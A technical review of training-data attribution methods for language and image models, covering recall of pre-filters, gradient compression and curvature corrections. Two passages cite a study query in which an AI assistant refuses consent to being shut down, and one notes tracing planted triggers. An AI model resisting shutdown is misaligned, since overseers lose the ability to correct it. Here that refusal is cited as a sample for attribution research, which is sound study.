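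Recall also depended on whether the model's prediction was correct. It was higher for harmful examples than for helpful ones when the prediction was correct, and lower when the prediction was wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest this may be because wrong predictions tend to have a few very helpful examples and many moderately harmful ones. These results date from 2020 and come from a small classifier with its first nine layers frozen, so they may not carry over to current language models.

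FASTIF is better known for its total speed-up of about 80 times. The nearest-neighbour search accounts for a factor of 8 to 10. Better settings for the inverse-Hessian-vector product cut the remaining time by 55–70%, and running on four GPUs more than halved it again. The 80-fold figure compares four GPUs with one; on a single GPU, the speed-up was 38 times. The 80-fold figure also applies to a retained set of only 1,000 examples. These are all among the nearest 5,000, so their recall cannot exceed the roughly 20% measured for the larger set.

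Guo and colleagues also report a correlation of more than 99% between the fast influence scores and the full ones. This correlation covers only the examples that the filter keeps, because the fast method does not score the others. Filtering does not change the scores of the examples it keeps, so the correlation measures the accuracy of the faster inverse-Hessian-vector product. It does not show whether the filter discards influential examples.

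Their retraining test is better evidence for the filter. For ten queries, they removed up to 100 of the most influential training examples and retrained the model. Removing helpful examples raised the loss on the query and removing harmful ones lowered it, and the changes were about the same size whether the examples came from the fast method or the full one. This result is compatible with low recall if many training examples are nearly interchangeable, because the filter can miss most of the true top 100 and still find 100 others with a similar combined effect.

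Low recall may therefore be acceptable to someone who wants to repair a model. With FASTIF, Guo and colleagues repeatedly picked out training examples that helped on a few queries and fine-tuned the model on them. This improved accuracy by more than 5.8% on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues, and fine-tuning on the queries themselves gave about 2.5% less. But someone who wants to know whether a particular document caused an output needs a filter that keeps that document.

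### Matching words

Even one forward pass per document is a lot of computation for a pretraining corpus. Search engines have long used a much faster method. They look for documents that share words with the query, and give more weight to rare words. This weighting is called TF-IDF, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency".

Grosse and colleagues used a variant of it to choose candidates for their influence calculations, expecting that relevant training sequences would share at least some tokens with the query. In a corpus of $C$ documents, a token that appears in $n_t$ of them gets the weight

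$$\text{IDF}(t) = \log\left(\frac{C - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5} + 1\right).$$

In a corpus of a million documents, a token found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, and a token found in only 100 has a weight of 9.2. The formula depends only on whether a token is present, so a document's score is the sum of the weights of the query tokens it contains.

BM25 also takes account of how often a word appears and how long the document is. The version that Anders and colleagues used is

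$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w} n_w(q)\;\text{IDF}(w)\;\frac{n_w(d)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{d}\right)+n_w(d)},$$

where $n_w(q)$ and $n_w(d)$ are the number of times word $w$ occurs in the query and the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar{d}$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The fraction rises towards 1 as a word is repeated. In a document of average length with $k_1 = 1.5$, one occurrence earns 40% of the word's weight and ten occurrences earn 87%. The constant $b$ sets how much a long document loses for its length.

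Word matching scales much further than gradient methods. Anders and colleagues point to OLMoTrace, which traces the outputs of a language model with 32 billion parameters to its training data of several trillion tokens in real time. It matches strings and ranks the results with BM25. A word index also does not depend on the model, so researchers can build it once and use it for every model trained on the same corpus. Retraining a model does not change which documents match a given text.

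Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 sequences that best matched each query. Some of the influential sequences they found this way were informative, but they concluded that the filter biased their results significantly. First, it makes queries hard to compare. If two queries have different influential sequences, the model may have learned the two behaviours from different data, or the filter may have supplied different candidates. Second, word matching hides cases where a model generalises from text related to the query only at an abstract level, and these cases were among the most interesting to them. For example, one of their queries was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. A story about a character pleading for its life could well have influenced that answer, but if it shared few words with the query, the filter would discard it before anyone calculated its influence.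 Their other approach was to search unfiltered data and share the computation among many queries.

### How many influential documents BM25 finds

Anders and colleagues quantified this bias, which Grosse and colleagues had not done, in their comparison of BM25 with influence functions. They used Gemini to write 100 opening phrases, such as "The capital city of France is" and "To open the locked door, you'll need", and had six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters complete them. Each phrase and its completion formed a query. They ranked the same 100,000 web documents for every query, once by BM25 and once by the absolute value of the EK-FAC influence score.

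For OLMo2-1B, 11% of BM25's top 100 documents were also among the 100 most influential, against 0.1% expected by chance. A BM25 filter that kept the top 1% of the collection (1,000 documents) would have a recall of 28% for the 100 most influential documents, and one that kept the top 20% (20,000 documents) would have a recall of about 65%.

These recalls and those of FASTIF's filter can be set against the saving in gradients, $1/f$:

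| Filter | Share kept | Recall | Reduction in gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer neighbours, BERT (Guo and colleagues) | 13% | about 60% | 8 times |
| Final-layer neighbours, BERT (Guo and colleagues) | 1.3% | about 20% | 78 times |
| BM25, OLMo2-1B (Anders and colleagues) | 20% | about 65% | 5 times |
| BM25, OLMo2-1B (Anders and colleagues) | 1% | 28% | 100 times |

The experiments used different models, data and kinds of query, so the table cannot show which filter is better. But both filters lost most of the top-ranked examples at the settings that saved the most work, and more than a third at the settings that saved much less.

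Agreement between the two rankings also varied widely by query, from almost complete to none, which the averages do not show. The top three documents for "Renewable energy sources include" were nearly the same under both methods, but those for "If you look closely, you will notice" had nothing in common, probably because only the first phrase names a topic. A word filter may therefore work better for factual queries than for vague ones, though Anders and colleagues did not sort their prompts by type and so could not test this.

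Agreement was also lopsided. Influence's top 1,000 contained 34% of BM25's top 100, while BM25's top 1,000 contained 28% of influence's top 100. At a depth of 20,000, the figures were about 80% and 65%. Documents that match the query's words thus tend to be influential, but many influential documents do not match its words. The other models showed the same pattern, although for Gemma3-1B the gap closed beyond a depth of about 5,000. Some individual documents were exceptions, such as BM25's third-ranked document for the locked-door query, an irrelevant text about Scrum (a method for managing software projects) that influence ranked 9,772nd. A second stage can demote a document like that, but the lopsided agreement means that BM25 more often ranks an influential document too low to keep.

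Anders and colleagues also present a proof of concept for pre-filtering. For each query, they took the 100 most influential documents and 100 random ones, and measured how well BM25 scores separated the two groups. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an influential document scores higher than a random one. The area was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they instead used influence to separate BM25's top 100 from random documents, it was 0.83. They see the higher figure as a sign that filtering with BM25 and refining with influence is viable, but it only shows that influence gives high scores to the documents BM25 chooses. The first test is more relevant to what BM25 misses, and they acknowledge that its 0.63 means BM25 may miss a considerable portion of the influential documents.

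Both numbers come from comparing influential documents with random ones, most of which are easy to rank lower, so they don't measure recall. To keep an influential document, a filter has to rank it above nearly all of the other 99,999. Two filters can have the same area and very different recall. Suppose one filter puts 26% of the influential documents at the very top of its ranking and scatters the rest at random, while another spreads all of them evenly over the top 74%. Both have an area of 0.63, but with a keep fraction of 1%, the first has a recall of about 27% and the second just over 1%.

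For a single query, the area equals the recall averaged over every keep fraction from 0 to 100%, so most of it comes from keep fractions that nobody would use. Anders and colleagues also pooled the scores of all 100 queries into one curve. BM25 scores are not comparable between queries, because a long query matches more words and gives every document a higher score. Pooling probably lowered the area, since drawing straight lines between their recall figures gives about 0.75. The recall figures are a better guide to what a filter would lose.

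Guo and colleagues measured recall directly in 2020, although the later study states that no earlier work had studied the quality of pre-filtering. The later study's new contribution is measuring recall for text that language models generate.

When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC influence with the plain gradient inner product, its agreement with BM25's top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. A simpler curvature approximation gave a figure in between. If the goal is to reproduce the ranking by influence with curvature, BM25 finds 11 of its top 100 documents without using the model. The gradient ranking must miss at least ten of that top 100, because it shares only one document with BM25's. The plain inner product favors long gradients, which may be why it has so little in common with a ranking based on the query's words. But the 1% compares gradients with BM25 rather than with influence, so it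 is not the recall of a gradient filter.

### Matching meaning

Anders and colleagues expected embeddings to do better than BM25 but did not test them. An embedding model maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, so it can match a document to a query even if they share no words.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of filter to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining data. They embedded the pretraining documents with Sentence Transformers, a family of small text encoders, and calculated influence only for the query's nearest neighbours. They preferred this to TF-IDF on the intuition that documents similar in meaning to the query are more relevant and easier to interpret than documents that only share words with it.

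In one example, a model with three billion parameters wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article among the candidates was about fortune cookies, and it explained that they are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the 19th century. The result is sensible, but an embedding search for fortune cookies would probably find this article without computing influence. The example also cannot show what the filter discarded.

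Bao and colleagues' larger experiment, which checked whether influence could find the sentences that state a given fact, does not test the filter either. The candidates for each question were the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random sentences. Because the correct sentences were always included, the experiment tested only the second stage and could not show whether a filter would have missed them.

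Embeddings, like word matching, don't measure what the model learned from a text, which is probably why they did much worse than gradients in the flipped-label experiments. An embedding filter is therefore a poor choice for finding wrong labels, unless the embedded text includes the label.

### Nearest neighbours for generated images

The most direct test of a feature filter comes from image generation. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* uses a slow second stage that makes the model unlearn a generated image, then measures which training images it now reconstructs less well. Scoring all of the roughly 118,000 training images takes about two hours per query. The researchers needed scores for 5,000 queries, so for each one they kept only the 10,000 training images nearest to it according to DINO, an image-representation network trained without labels. This cut the time to 15 minutes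 per query.

To check the filter, the researchers removed the top-ranked images for each of 110 queries, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much the loss on the generated image rose. With or without the filter, the loss rose by 0.0058 when they removed the top 500 images and by 0.0071 when they removed the top 1,000. When they removed the top 4,000, it rose by about 0.011 without the filter and 0.0097 with it. Removing random images raised the loss by 0.0035. So the filter did no measurable harm until they removed 4,000 images, which is 40% of the images it had kept.

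This result agrees with Guo and colleagues' smaller retraining test, and it is the best evidence that a filter without gradients can be good enough. Both tests measure the combined effect of the chosen examples, not recall.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of features. When the researchers skipped the second stage and removed the 500 nearest images, the loss rose by 3.6 if they had compared raw pixels, hardly more than for random images. It rose by 3.8 with caption embeddings from CLIP, a model that links images and text, by 4.2 with CLIP's image embeddings and by 4.8 with DINO. Yet the caption embeddings matched the unlearning method's ranking better than either kind of image embedding did, so the features that best reproduce a compute-intensive ranking are not always the best for predicting the effect of retraining.

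Features can also be trained for the task. The researchers tuned a combination of DINO and caption embeddings on the unlearning scores of 4,900 queries. Removing the 500 images nearest to a query under the tuned embeddings raised the loss by 5.3, and a search took about 19 milliseconds. This recovers most of the effect of the slower unlearning method, but the tuning first requires computing unlearning scores for thousands of queries.

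Scoring the whole training set was infeasible for Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* instead takes each query's 100,000 nearest neighbours from a collection of 400 million images and treats the unlearning method's ranking of them as the correct answer. An influential image outside that 0.025% of the collection is therefore never counted as a miss.

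## The case for scoring every example

The text and feature filters with measured recall all lost many of the most influential examples. Scoring every example would avoid that loss, if it took little enough compute. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 160 billion tokens of a language model's pretraining corpus by gradient and report needing neither a subsample nor a pre-filter. Searches on this scale either reuse each training gradient for many queries or compress the gradients to fit on disk.

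### Sharing one pass among many queries

Query batching first computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product $s_q$ for every query in a batch, then goes through the training data once. For each training example, it computes the gradient $g_z$, takes its dot product with every $s_q$, stores the scores and discards the gradient. A batch of a hundred queries therefore needs the same number of training gradients as a single query.

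Each $s_q$ is as large as the model, so holding many in memory is difficult. Grosse and colleagues stored low-rank approximations instead. The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix formed by summing one outer product per token, so a query of 20 tokens has gradient matrices of rank 20 at most. This limit no longer holds after multiplying by the inverse curvature, but a rank-32 approximation still gave almost the same influence scores on a model with 52 billion parameters. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, rank 32 means storing $32\times(4{,}096+16{,}384)$, or about 655,000 numbers, instead of 67 million. This lets hundreds of queries fit in memory together.

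Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens in this way, still only a fraction of the corpus. To check whether that was enough, they fitted a power law to each query's highest influence scores and estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the ten best from their word filter. For most queries, they would need about five million. The word filter needed only 10,000 gradients per query, so by this estimate a scan takes less computation per query only when it serves more than about 500 queries.

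Scoring every example can find sequences that share few words with the query. When the query was an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down, the scan found a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave the ship's computer behind.

### Shrinking each gradient

Random projection multiplies a gradient of $p$ numbers by a fixed random matrix $\Phi$ with only $k$ rows, where $k$ is much smaller than $p$. If the entries of $\Phi$ are independent with mean zero and variance $1/k$, inner products survive on average:

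$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Phi g_q)\cdot(\Phi g_z)\big] = g_q\cdot g_z.$$

Any single draw of $\Phi$ adds some error. If its entries are Gaussian, the error for two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1 has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. This depends on $k$ and not on the number of parameters, so the method can work on very large models. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, $k$ only has to grow in proportion to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ to preserve every distance among $n$ vectors to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$.

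With $k = 65{,}536$, the typical error in a cosine is about 0.004, but some errors in a large corpus will be much larger. Among 365 million unrelated examples, the highest estimated cosine would be about 0.02 by chance, so a relevant example with a true cosine below that could easily rank behind unrelated ones.

The projection matrix can itself be too large to store. For the weight matrix above and $k=4{,}096$, a dense $\Phi$ would have 275 billion entries. Current methods therefore project the gradient matrix $M$ from both sides, replacing it with the 64-by-64 matrix $P_1 M P_2^\top$. $P_1$ and $P_2$ have 64 rows each and 1.3 million entries in total. Software can also project the layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them, which avoids building $M$ but still requires the backward pass.

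Curvature is also easier to handle after projection. Writing $\hat g_z = \Phi g_z$ for the compressed gradient, one can approximate the curvature by

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \hat g_z\,\hat g_z^\top,$$

which has $k$ rows and columns instead of billions. The influence score then splits into two matching halves:

$$\hat g_q^\top R^{-1}\hat g_z = \big(R^{-1/2}\hat g_q\big)\cdot\big(R^{-1/2}\hat g_z\big).$$

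Each training example therefore needs one multiplication by $R^{-1/2}$, known as whitening, before its vector goes into the index. After that, an influence score is a dot product and takes no longer to compute than a gradient inner product.

### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, puts these pieces together. For each training passage, and again for each query, it

1. computes the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings;
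2. divides each component by its typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated during training, so that parameters with habitually large gradients do not dominate;
3. projects the result from both sides, down to 65,536 numbers;
4. multiplies by $R^{-1/2}$;
5. scales the vector to length 1, so that the final dot product is a cosine.

The matrix in step 4 is unusual. The queries were factual prompts built from templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and with an ordinary $R$ the top results included many passages that merely resembled the template. Chang and colleagues therefore used a mixture,

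$$R = \alpha R_{\text{query}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{train}},$$

whose first term comes from the queries' own gradients. Directions that all the queries share then count for less. They set $\alpha$ to 0.99 for the full corpus, which weakens roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions.

TrackStar scored all 365 million passages in C4, a collection of web text, for each of 5,415 factual queries. The model under study had eight billion parameters and was trained on C4. The index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, while uncompressed gradients at 16 bits per number would have taken nearly six million terabytes.

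One test measures influence without retraining by training the finished model for one step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Over the top ten passages, the average rise was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar, 0.83 for BM25 and 0.54 for a text-embedding model. This result favours scoring every example by gradient, but the test suits gradient methods because gradient similarity is also derived from a single training step. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

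A larger pool of candidates also gives an inaccurate score more chances to go wrong. TRAK, an earlier projection method, did reasonably well at picking the sentences that state a fact from among 300 distractors. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always right, was 0.401. Against all 19.6 million sentences in the same dataset, it fell to 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the way TRAK calculates its gradients and to its lack of normalisation. TrackStar reached 0.365 on the full set, but it also returned some odd results. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, its top passage was an announcement for a comics podcast. A word filter would probably have removed that passage, so filters can prevent some errors even though they cause others.

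### Smaller indexes

Reading the index from disk takes up most of a query's time. When *LoRIF* tested LoGra, a projection method similar to TrackStar, on GPT-2, reading accounted for 96% of the 211 seconds needed for a batch of queries. LoRIF therefore compresses the projected gradients a second time, approximating each layer's projected matrix by the outer product of two vectors. This shrinks a 384-by-96 matrix from 36,864 numbers to 480. The paper found that it was better to use the saved space for a larger projection than for a more exact approximation.

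A larger projection needs a larger curvature matrix, so LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions in which curvature is highest. If these directions are $v_1,\dots,v_r$ with curvatures $\sigma_i^2$, and $\lambda$ is the damping constant, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\hat g_q\cdot\hat g_z \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,(v_i\cdot\hat g_q)(v_i\cdot\hat g_z)\right].$$

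This is the gradient inner product with most of the contribution from the high-curvature directions removed. When $r=0$, it equals the inner product.

The paper trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 232,585 text sequences, and compared each method's predictions with the results of retraining on random halves of the data:

| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Storage (GiB) | Time for a batch of queries |
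|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with full gradients | 0.39 | 2 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 | 4.8 minutes |
| LoGra, large index | 0.31 | 575 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoGra, medium index | 0.21 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| Gradient inner product, large index | 0.06 | 575 | 3.5 minutes |

The times exclude building the index. LoRIF's advantage over LoGra grew on larger models, where retraining was impossible and the paper used a version of Chang and colleagues' one-step test instead. On Olmo3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF scored 0.99 with a 647 GiB index and LoGra scored 0.55 with a 1,639 GiB index. On Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF scored 0.39 and LoGra 0.18, and LoRIF again used less storage and time.

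### Skipping the backward pass

RISE, a method developed by Ran and colleagues, stores only output-layer gradients, which are available from a forward pass. They chose this layer because it has by far the largest gradients. In a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, its squared gradient was up to 27.8 times that of the average layer.

An output-layer gradient combines the final hidden state with the prediction error, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Ran and colleagues found that 128 likely tokens plus the correct one, about 0.24% of the vocabulary, account for 99.6% of the squared error. RISE keeps only tokens like these, then compresses the hidden state and the error with CountSketch. This fast form of random projection gives each entry a random sign and adds it to one of a fixed number of buckets.

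Comparing errors token by token treats synonyms as unrelated. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", it ranked "Feline dozing on coverlet" below an advertisement for cat food and blankets. RISE therefore adds a second comparison that multiplies the error by the output layer's weights, so that tokens with similar meanings count as similar. This moved the "Feline" sentence above the advertisement.

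On Pythia-1B, RISE's index was 28 to 112 times smaller than that of RapidIn, an earlier method that stores compressed gradients. RISE also scaled to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, where RapidIn ran out of memory. Ran and colleagues tested whether RISE could find training examples that contained a planted trigger, separate financial from medical text, and select data for further pretraining. In the pretraining test, the selected data gave 2.8 times lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on control data than the baselines did.

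These results are useful, but none measures how closely output-layer scores match influence computed over the whole model. Grosse and colleagues give a reason to expect the two to differ. They found that influence was spread evenly through the layers on average, but that the middle layers accounted for the most abstract connections, while the layers nearest the output stayed closer to the specific tokens. Large gradients are also weak evidence of large influence, because curvature correction often shrinks the large components of the gradient.

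*Influcoder* scores most of the data without computing gradients. It first computed gradient cosines between 3,000 training examples and 1,500 queries for Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, using only the gradients of LoRA adapters (small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning). It then trained a 68-million-parameter text encoder so that the cosines between its embeddings reproduced the gradient rankings. The encoder scored new examples 35 times faster than LoGra on Qwen3-4B and 18 times faster on a smaller version of Qwen3. On the smaller model, the time saved made up for the work of training the encoder after 25,000 examples.

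Influcoder did nearly as well as real gradients at finding 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000, with Pythia-1B as the language model. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.646, against 0.659 for the gradient method LESS. The same kind of encoder without the training reached 0.544. Influcoder took about six minutes, including its training, and LESS took 80 minutes.

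However, the encoder's accuracy depends heavily on new data resembling its training data. One version was trained on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the gradient scores on other Dolly examples but only 0.06 on ordinary web text, which makes it useless there. Both figures are for each example's average score over all queries, which is easier to predict than a separate ranking for each query. Because the encoder is trained on cosines computed without curvature, it also learns their errors.

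### The pass over the training data

TrackStar and LoRIF make queries fast, but both still need a gradient for every training example, and *LoRIF* acknowledges that computing these can take about as much computation as training. Pretraining Chang and colleagues' model took two passes over its corpus, so the gradients for their index took roughly half as much computation as pretraining. For its large models, *LoRIF* indexed only the fine-tuning data and cut each example to 1,024 or 512 tokens.

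The compute an index takes per query depends on how many queries share it. The C4 index needed 365 million gradients, or about 67,000 per query when spread over 5,415 queries. That is only about seven times as many as a filter that keeps 10,000 candidates would need, but a single query would require all 365 million. A gradient index, unlike a word index, is also specific to one checkpoint of one model, so a developer who retrains has to rebuild it. Sindlinger and colleagues used compressed gradients but still subsampled, because they found that scoring their full corpus would take too much compute.

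### How compression changes the ranking

An exhaustive search avoids the filter's errors, but projecting the gradients introduces others. *Influcoder* measured the effect of projection alone most directly, by comparing rankings from full and projected adapter gradients on Qwen3-1.7B. The average rank correlation per query was 0.955 with 8,192 dimensions and 0.974 with 65,536. Larger models needed more dimensions for the same accuracy. Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with TrackStar, whose results had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions for their two smaller models but were still improving for the largest. The size of the index stopped them from testing more dimensions.

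Those correlations cover the whole ranking, so they are weak evidence of whether the top 100 examples stay the same. Projection also seems to reduce accuracy more when the method uses curvature. When *LoRIF* shrank LoGra's projected gradients by a factor of 16, the correlation with retraining fell from 0.31 to 0.14. A likely reason is that multiplying by the inverse curvature magnifies the directions in which gradients are small, along with the projection noise in them.

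Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying the same curvature approximation, K-FAC (EK-FAC without its final correction step):

- Query batching multiplies full training gradients by rank-32 query gradients.
- The sketched scheme whitens each full gradient and then projects it.
- The fused scheme merges whitening and projection into one pair of small matrices per layer, so it never forms the full whitened gradient. This is faster, but it has to apply the damping less exactly.

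One experiment scored 500,000 sentences with a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, using 16 pairs of queries for each of four grammatical phenomena. Rankings from the sketched and fused schemes had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings from query batching. Within a scheme, K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings correlated at 0.97 or above, so in this experiment the method of saving memory changed the ranking more than the choice between these curvature approximations did.

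This seems to conflict with Grosse and colleagues' finding that rank 32 causes almost no error. But they compared scores for single queries, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues compared differences between the scores for a grammatical sentence and an almost identical ungrammatical one, and only over training sentences that contained the phenomenon. Subtracting two similar scores removes most of what they share and leaves the approximation errors, so low agreement is less surprising. The ordinary correlations, which give more weight to extreme scores, were also higher, at 0.55 to 0.85, so the schemes probably disagree most about sentences with middling scores.

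The practical difference was small at the top of the ranking. Query batching was never the best scheme at placing sentences with the phenomenon in the top ten, but it trailed the best by at most six percentage points. None of the three schemes is exact, and 16 query pairs per phenomenon are too few to determine which is most accurate. A filter's measured recall may still depend on which version of the influence score is treated as the truth.

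### Compressed scores as the pre-filter

A method can also combine compression and filtering by ranking the whole training set with compressed scores, then rescoring the top of that ranking with full gradients. The first stage only has to keep the important examples above the cut-off, in any order, so small projection errors matter mainly for examples near the cut-off.

The GPT-2 results in *LoRIF* show why this combination is attractive. Full-gradient EK-FAC had the highest correlation with retraining but took 20 hours, while the large compressed indexes came fairly close in under five minutes. If a batch of queries shared one retained set containing 5% of the examples, EK-FAC would need to score about 11,600 sequences, which would take roughly an hour. But unrelated queries would retain different examples, and 20 of them could together retain the whole training set, so the combination suits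 a few queries at a time. *LoRIF* does not test the combination, so it is unknown how much of EK-FAC's extra accuracy it would recover.

The same results count against using the plain gradient inner product as the first stage once an index exists. Adding curvature to LoGra's stored gradients lengthened the search from 210 to 211 seconds and raised the correlation with retraining from 0.06 to 0.31. The gain was smaller on Olmo3-7B, where the one-step score rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Normalisation may close much of the gap without a curvature matrix. In Chang and colleagues' search of C4, the top passages by inner product raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.04 percentage points, because many of them were long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. The top passages by cosine raised it by 1.95 points, close to TrackStar's 2.11. Both versions included the optimiser's rescaling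 from step 2, so neither used entirely raw gradients, but the comparison suggests that a filter built on stored gradients should at least normalise them.

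## Whether the filter keeps the examples that influence would rank highest

A gradient filter, with or without normalisation, does not use curvature to rank training examples, but the second stage does. The filter's recall therefore depends on how much curvature changes the top of the ranking.

### What the curvature correction removes

We can split any gradient into components along the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of the Hessian. Let $h_j$ be the curvature along $v_j$, and let $a_j = g_q\cdot v_j$ and $b_j = g_z\cdot v_j$ be the components of the query gradient and the training gradient. With damping constant $\lambda$, the two scores are

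$$g_q\cdot g_z = \sum_j a_j b_j, \qquad g_q^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g_z = \sum_j \frac{a_j b_j}{h_j+\lambda}.$$

Both scores add up the same products, but influence first divides each one by the damped curvature.

The directions that influence shrinks most are common across the training data. For a model that predicts classes or tokens, the Gauss–Newton curvature along $v_j$ is the average squared component of the model's gradients along $v_j$, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If those predictions are close to the real labels, this is roughly the average of $b_j^2$ over the training set. High curvature therefore means that many training examples have large gradient components along $v_j$. A training example that resembles the query only in such a direction also resembles much of the rest of the data. Influence gives very little weight to this resemblance, which the inner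 product counts in full.

Suppose the Hessian is $\text{diag}(100, 1)$, the query gradient is $(1, 1)$ and there is no damping:

| Training gradient | Inner product | Cosine | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.32 | −0.49 |

If an inner-product filter keeps only one example, it keeps the first, which has almost no influence, and drops the second, which has the most. Normalising only makes these two tie. One training step on the third example would lower the query's loss, but its lasting effect is harmful, so a filter that selects harmful examples from the negative end of the ranking would miss it.

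Real models have far more uneven curvature than this. In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) estimated that the highest curvature of the language model OPT-1.3B is about 780 and the average over all directions is about 0.000009. With their damping constant of 5, the correction keeps $5/785$, or 0.6%, of a gradient's component along the direction of highest curvature, relative to a perfectly flat direction, and practically all of it along a direction of average curvature.

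The correction at least halves a component in any direction with a curvature of 5 or more. By their estimates, the curvatures of all 1.3 billion directions add up to about 12,000, so at most 2,400 directions can reach that threshold. But gradients are concentrated in these few directions, so they can still have a large effect on the ranking. The steepest one alone accounts for about 6% of the average squared gradient ($780/12{,}000$).

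Klochkov and Liu suggest that the steep directions may represent sentence structure and other general features of language, and the flat ones more specific content. To illustrate this, they took ten factual sentences on subjects such as the Mona Lisa and the Apollo 11 landing, added a paraphrase of each, and compared all 20 in pairs. Gradient cosine generally rated unrelated sentences as more similar than a normalised influence score did, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly when curvature was included. This supports the explanation, but comparing 20 short sentences of the same kind is very different from searching a training set.

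Klochkov and Liu also show that influence is a form of TF-IDF for a bag-of-words model, a very simple language model that ignores word order. Both influence and TF-IDF give less weight to what is common, which may help explain why Anders and colleagues found that BM25 agreed much better with influence than with the plain inner product.

The flat directions also matter for accuracy. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, trained small networks on images of digits and clothing, then computed influence using only directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The scores predicted the results of retraining less well when only the steeper directions remained. An inner product keeps the flat directions, but the steep ones can outweigh them.

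The same paper shows that an unfinished influence calculation can resemble the inner product. Stopping the usual iterative solver after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has nearly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping constant. With a step size of 0.001, stopping after 500 steps adds about 2 and stopping after 100 adds about 10. The extra damping brings the influence ranking closer to the inner-product ranking, so a gradient filter can have high recall simply because the second stage is inaccurate.

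### From correlation to recall

The eigenvector sums also give a rough estimate of how closely the two scores agree across a training set. Assume that the components $b_j$ average zero, do not correlate with each other and have an average square of $h_j$. The correlation between the inner product and influence is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j a_j^2\, \frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 h_j}\;\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2\, \frac{h_j}{(h_j+\lambda)^2}}}.$$

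With the Hessian and query gradient from the example above, $\rho$ is only 0.20 without damping. A damping constant of 10 raises it to 0.77. The same filter can also work well for one query and badly for another. If the query gradient is $(0.1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, so that it has little of the common component, $\rho$ is 0.71 even without damping.

To see what a given correlation means for recall, suppose that both scores follow a normal distribution across the training set. This is an illustration, not a measurement. The top 1% of examples by influence are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and a filter that keeps 10% has its cut-off at 1.28 standard deviations above the mean of the inner product. An example at that average top level survives the filter with probability

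$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.28-2.67\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability for four keep fractions:

| Correlation | Keep 1% | Keep 5% | Keep 10% | Keep 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 |

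When the filter's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with influence, a filter that keeps 10% of the training examples loses almost half of those that influence would rank highest. Keeping only a small share requires very close agreement. Even at a correlation of 0.95, a filter that keeps 1% loses about a quarter of those examples.

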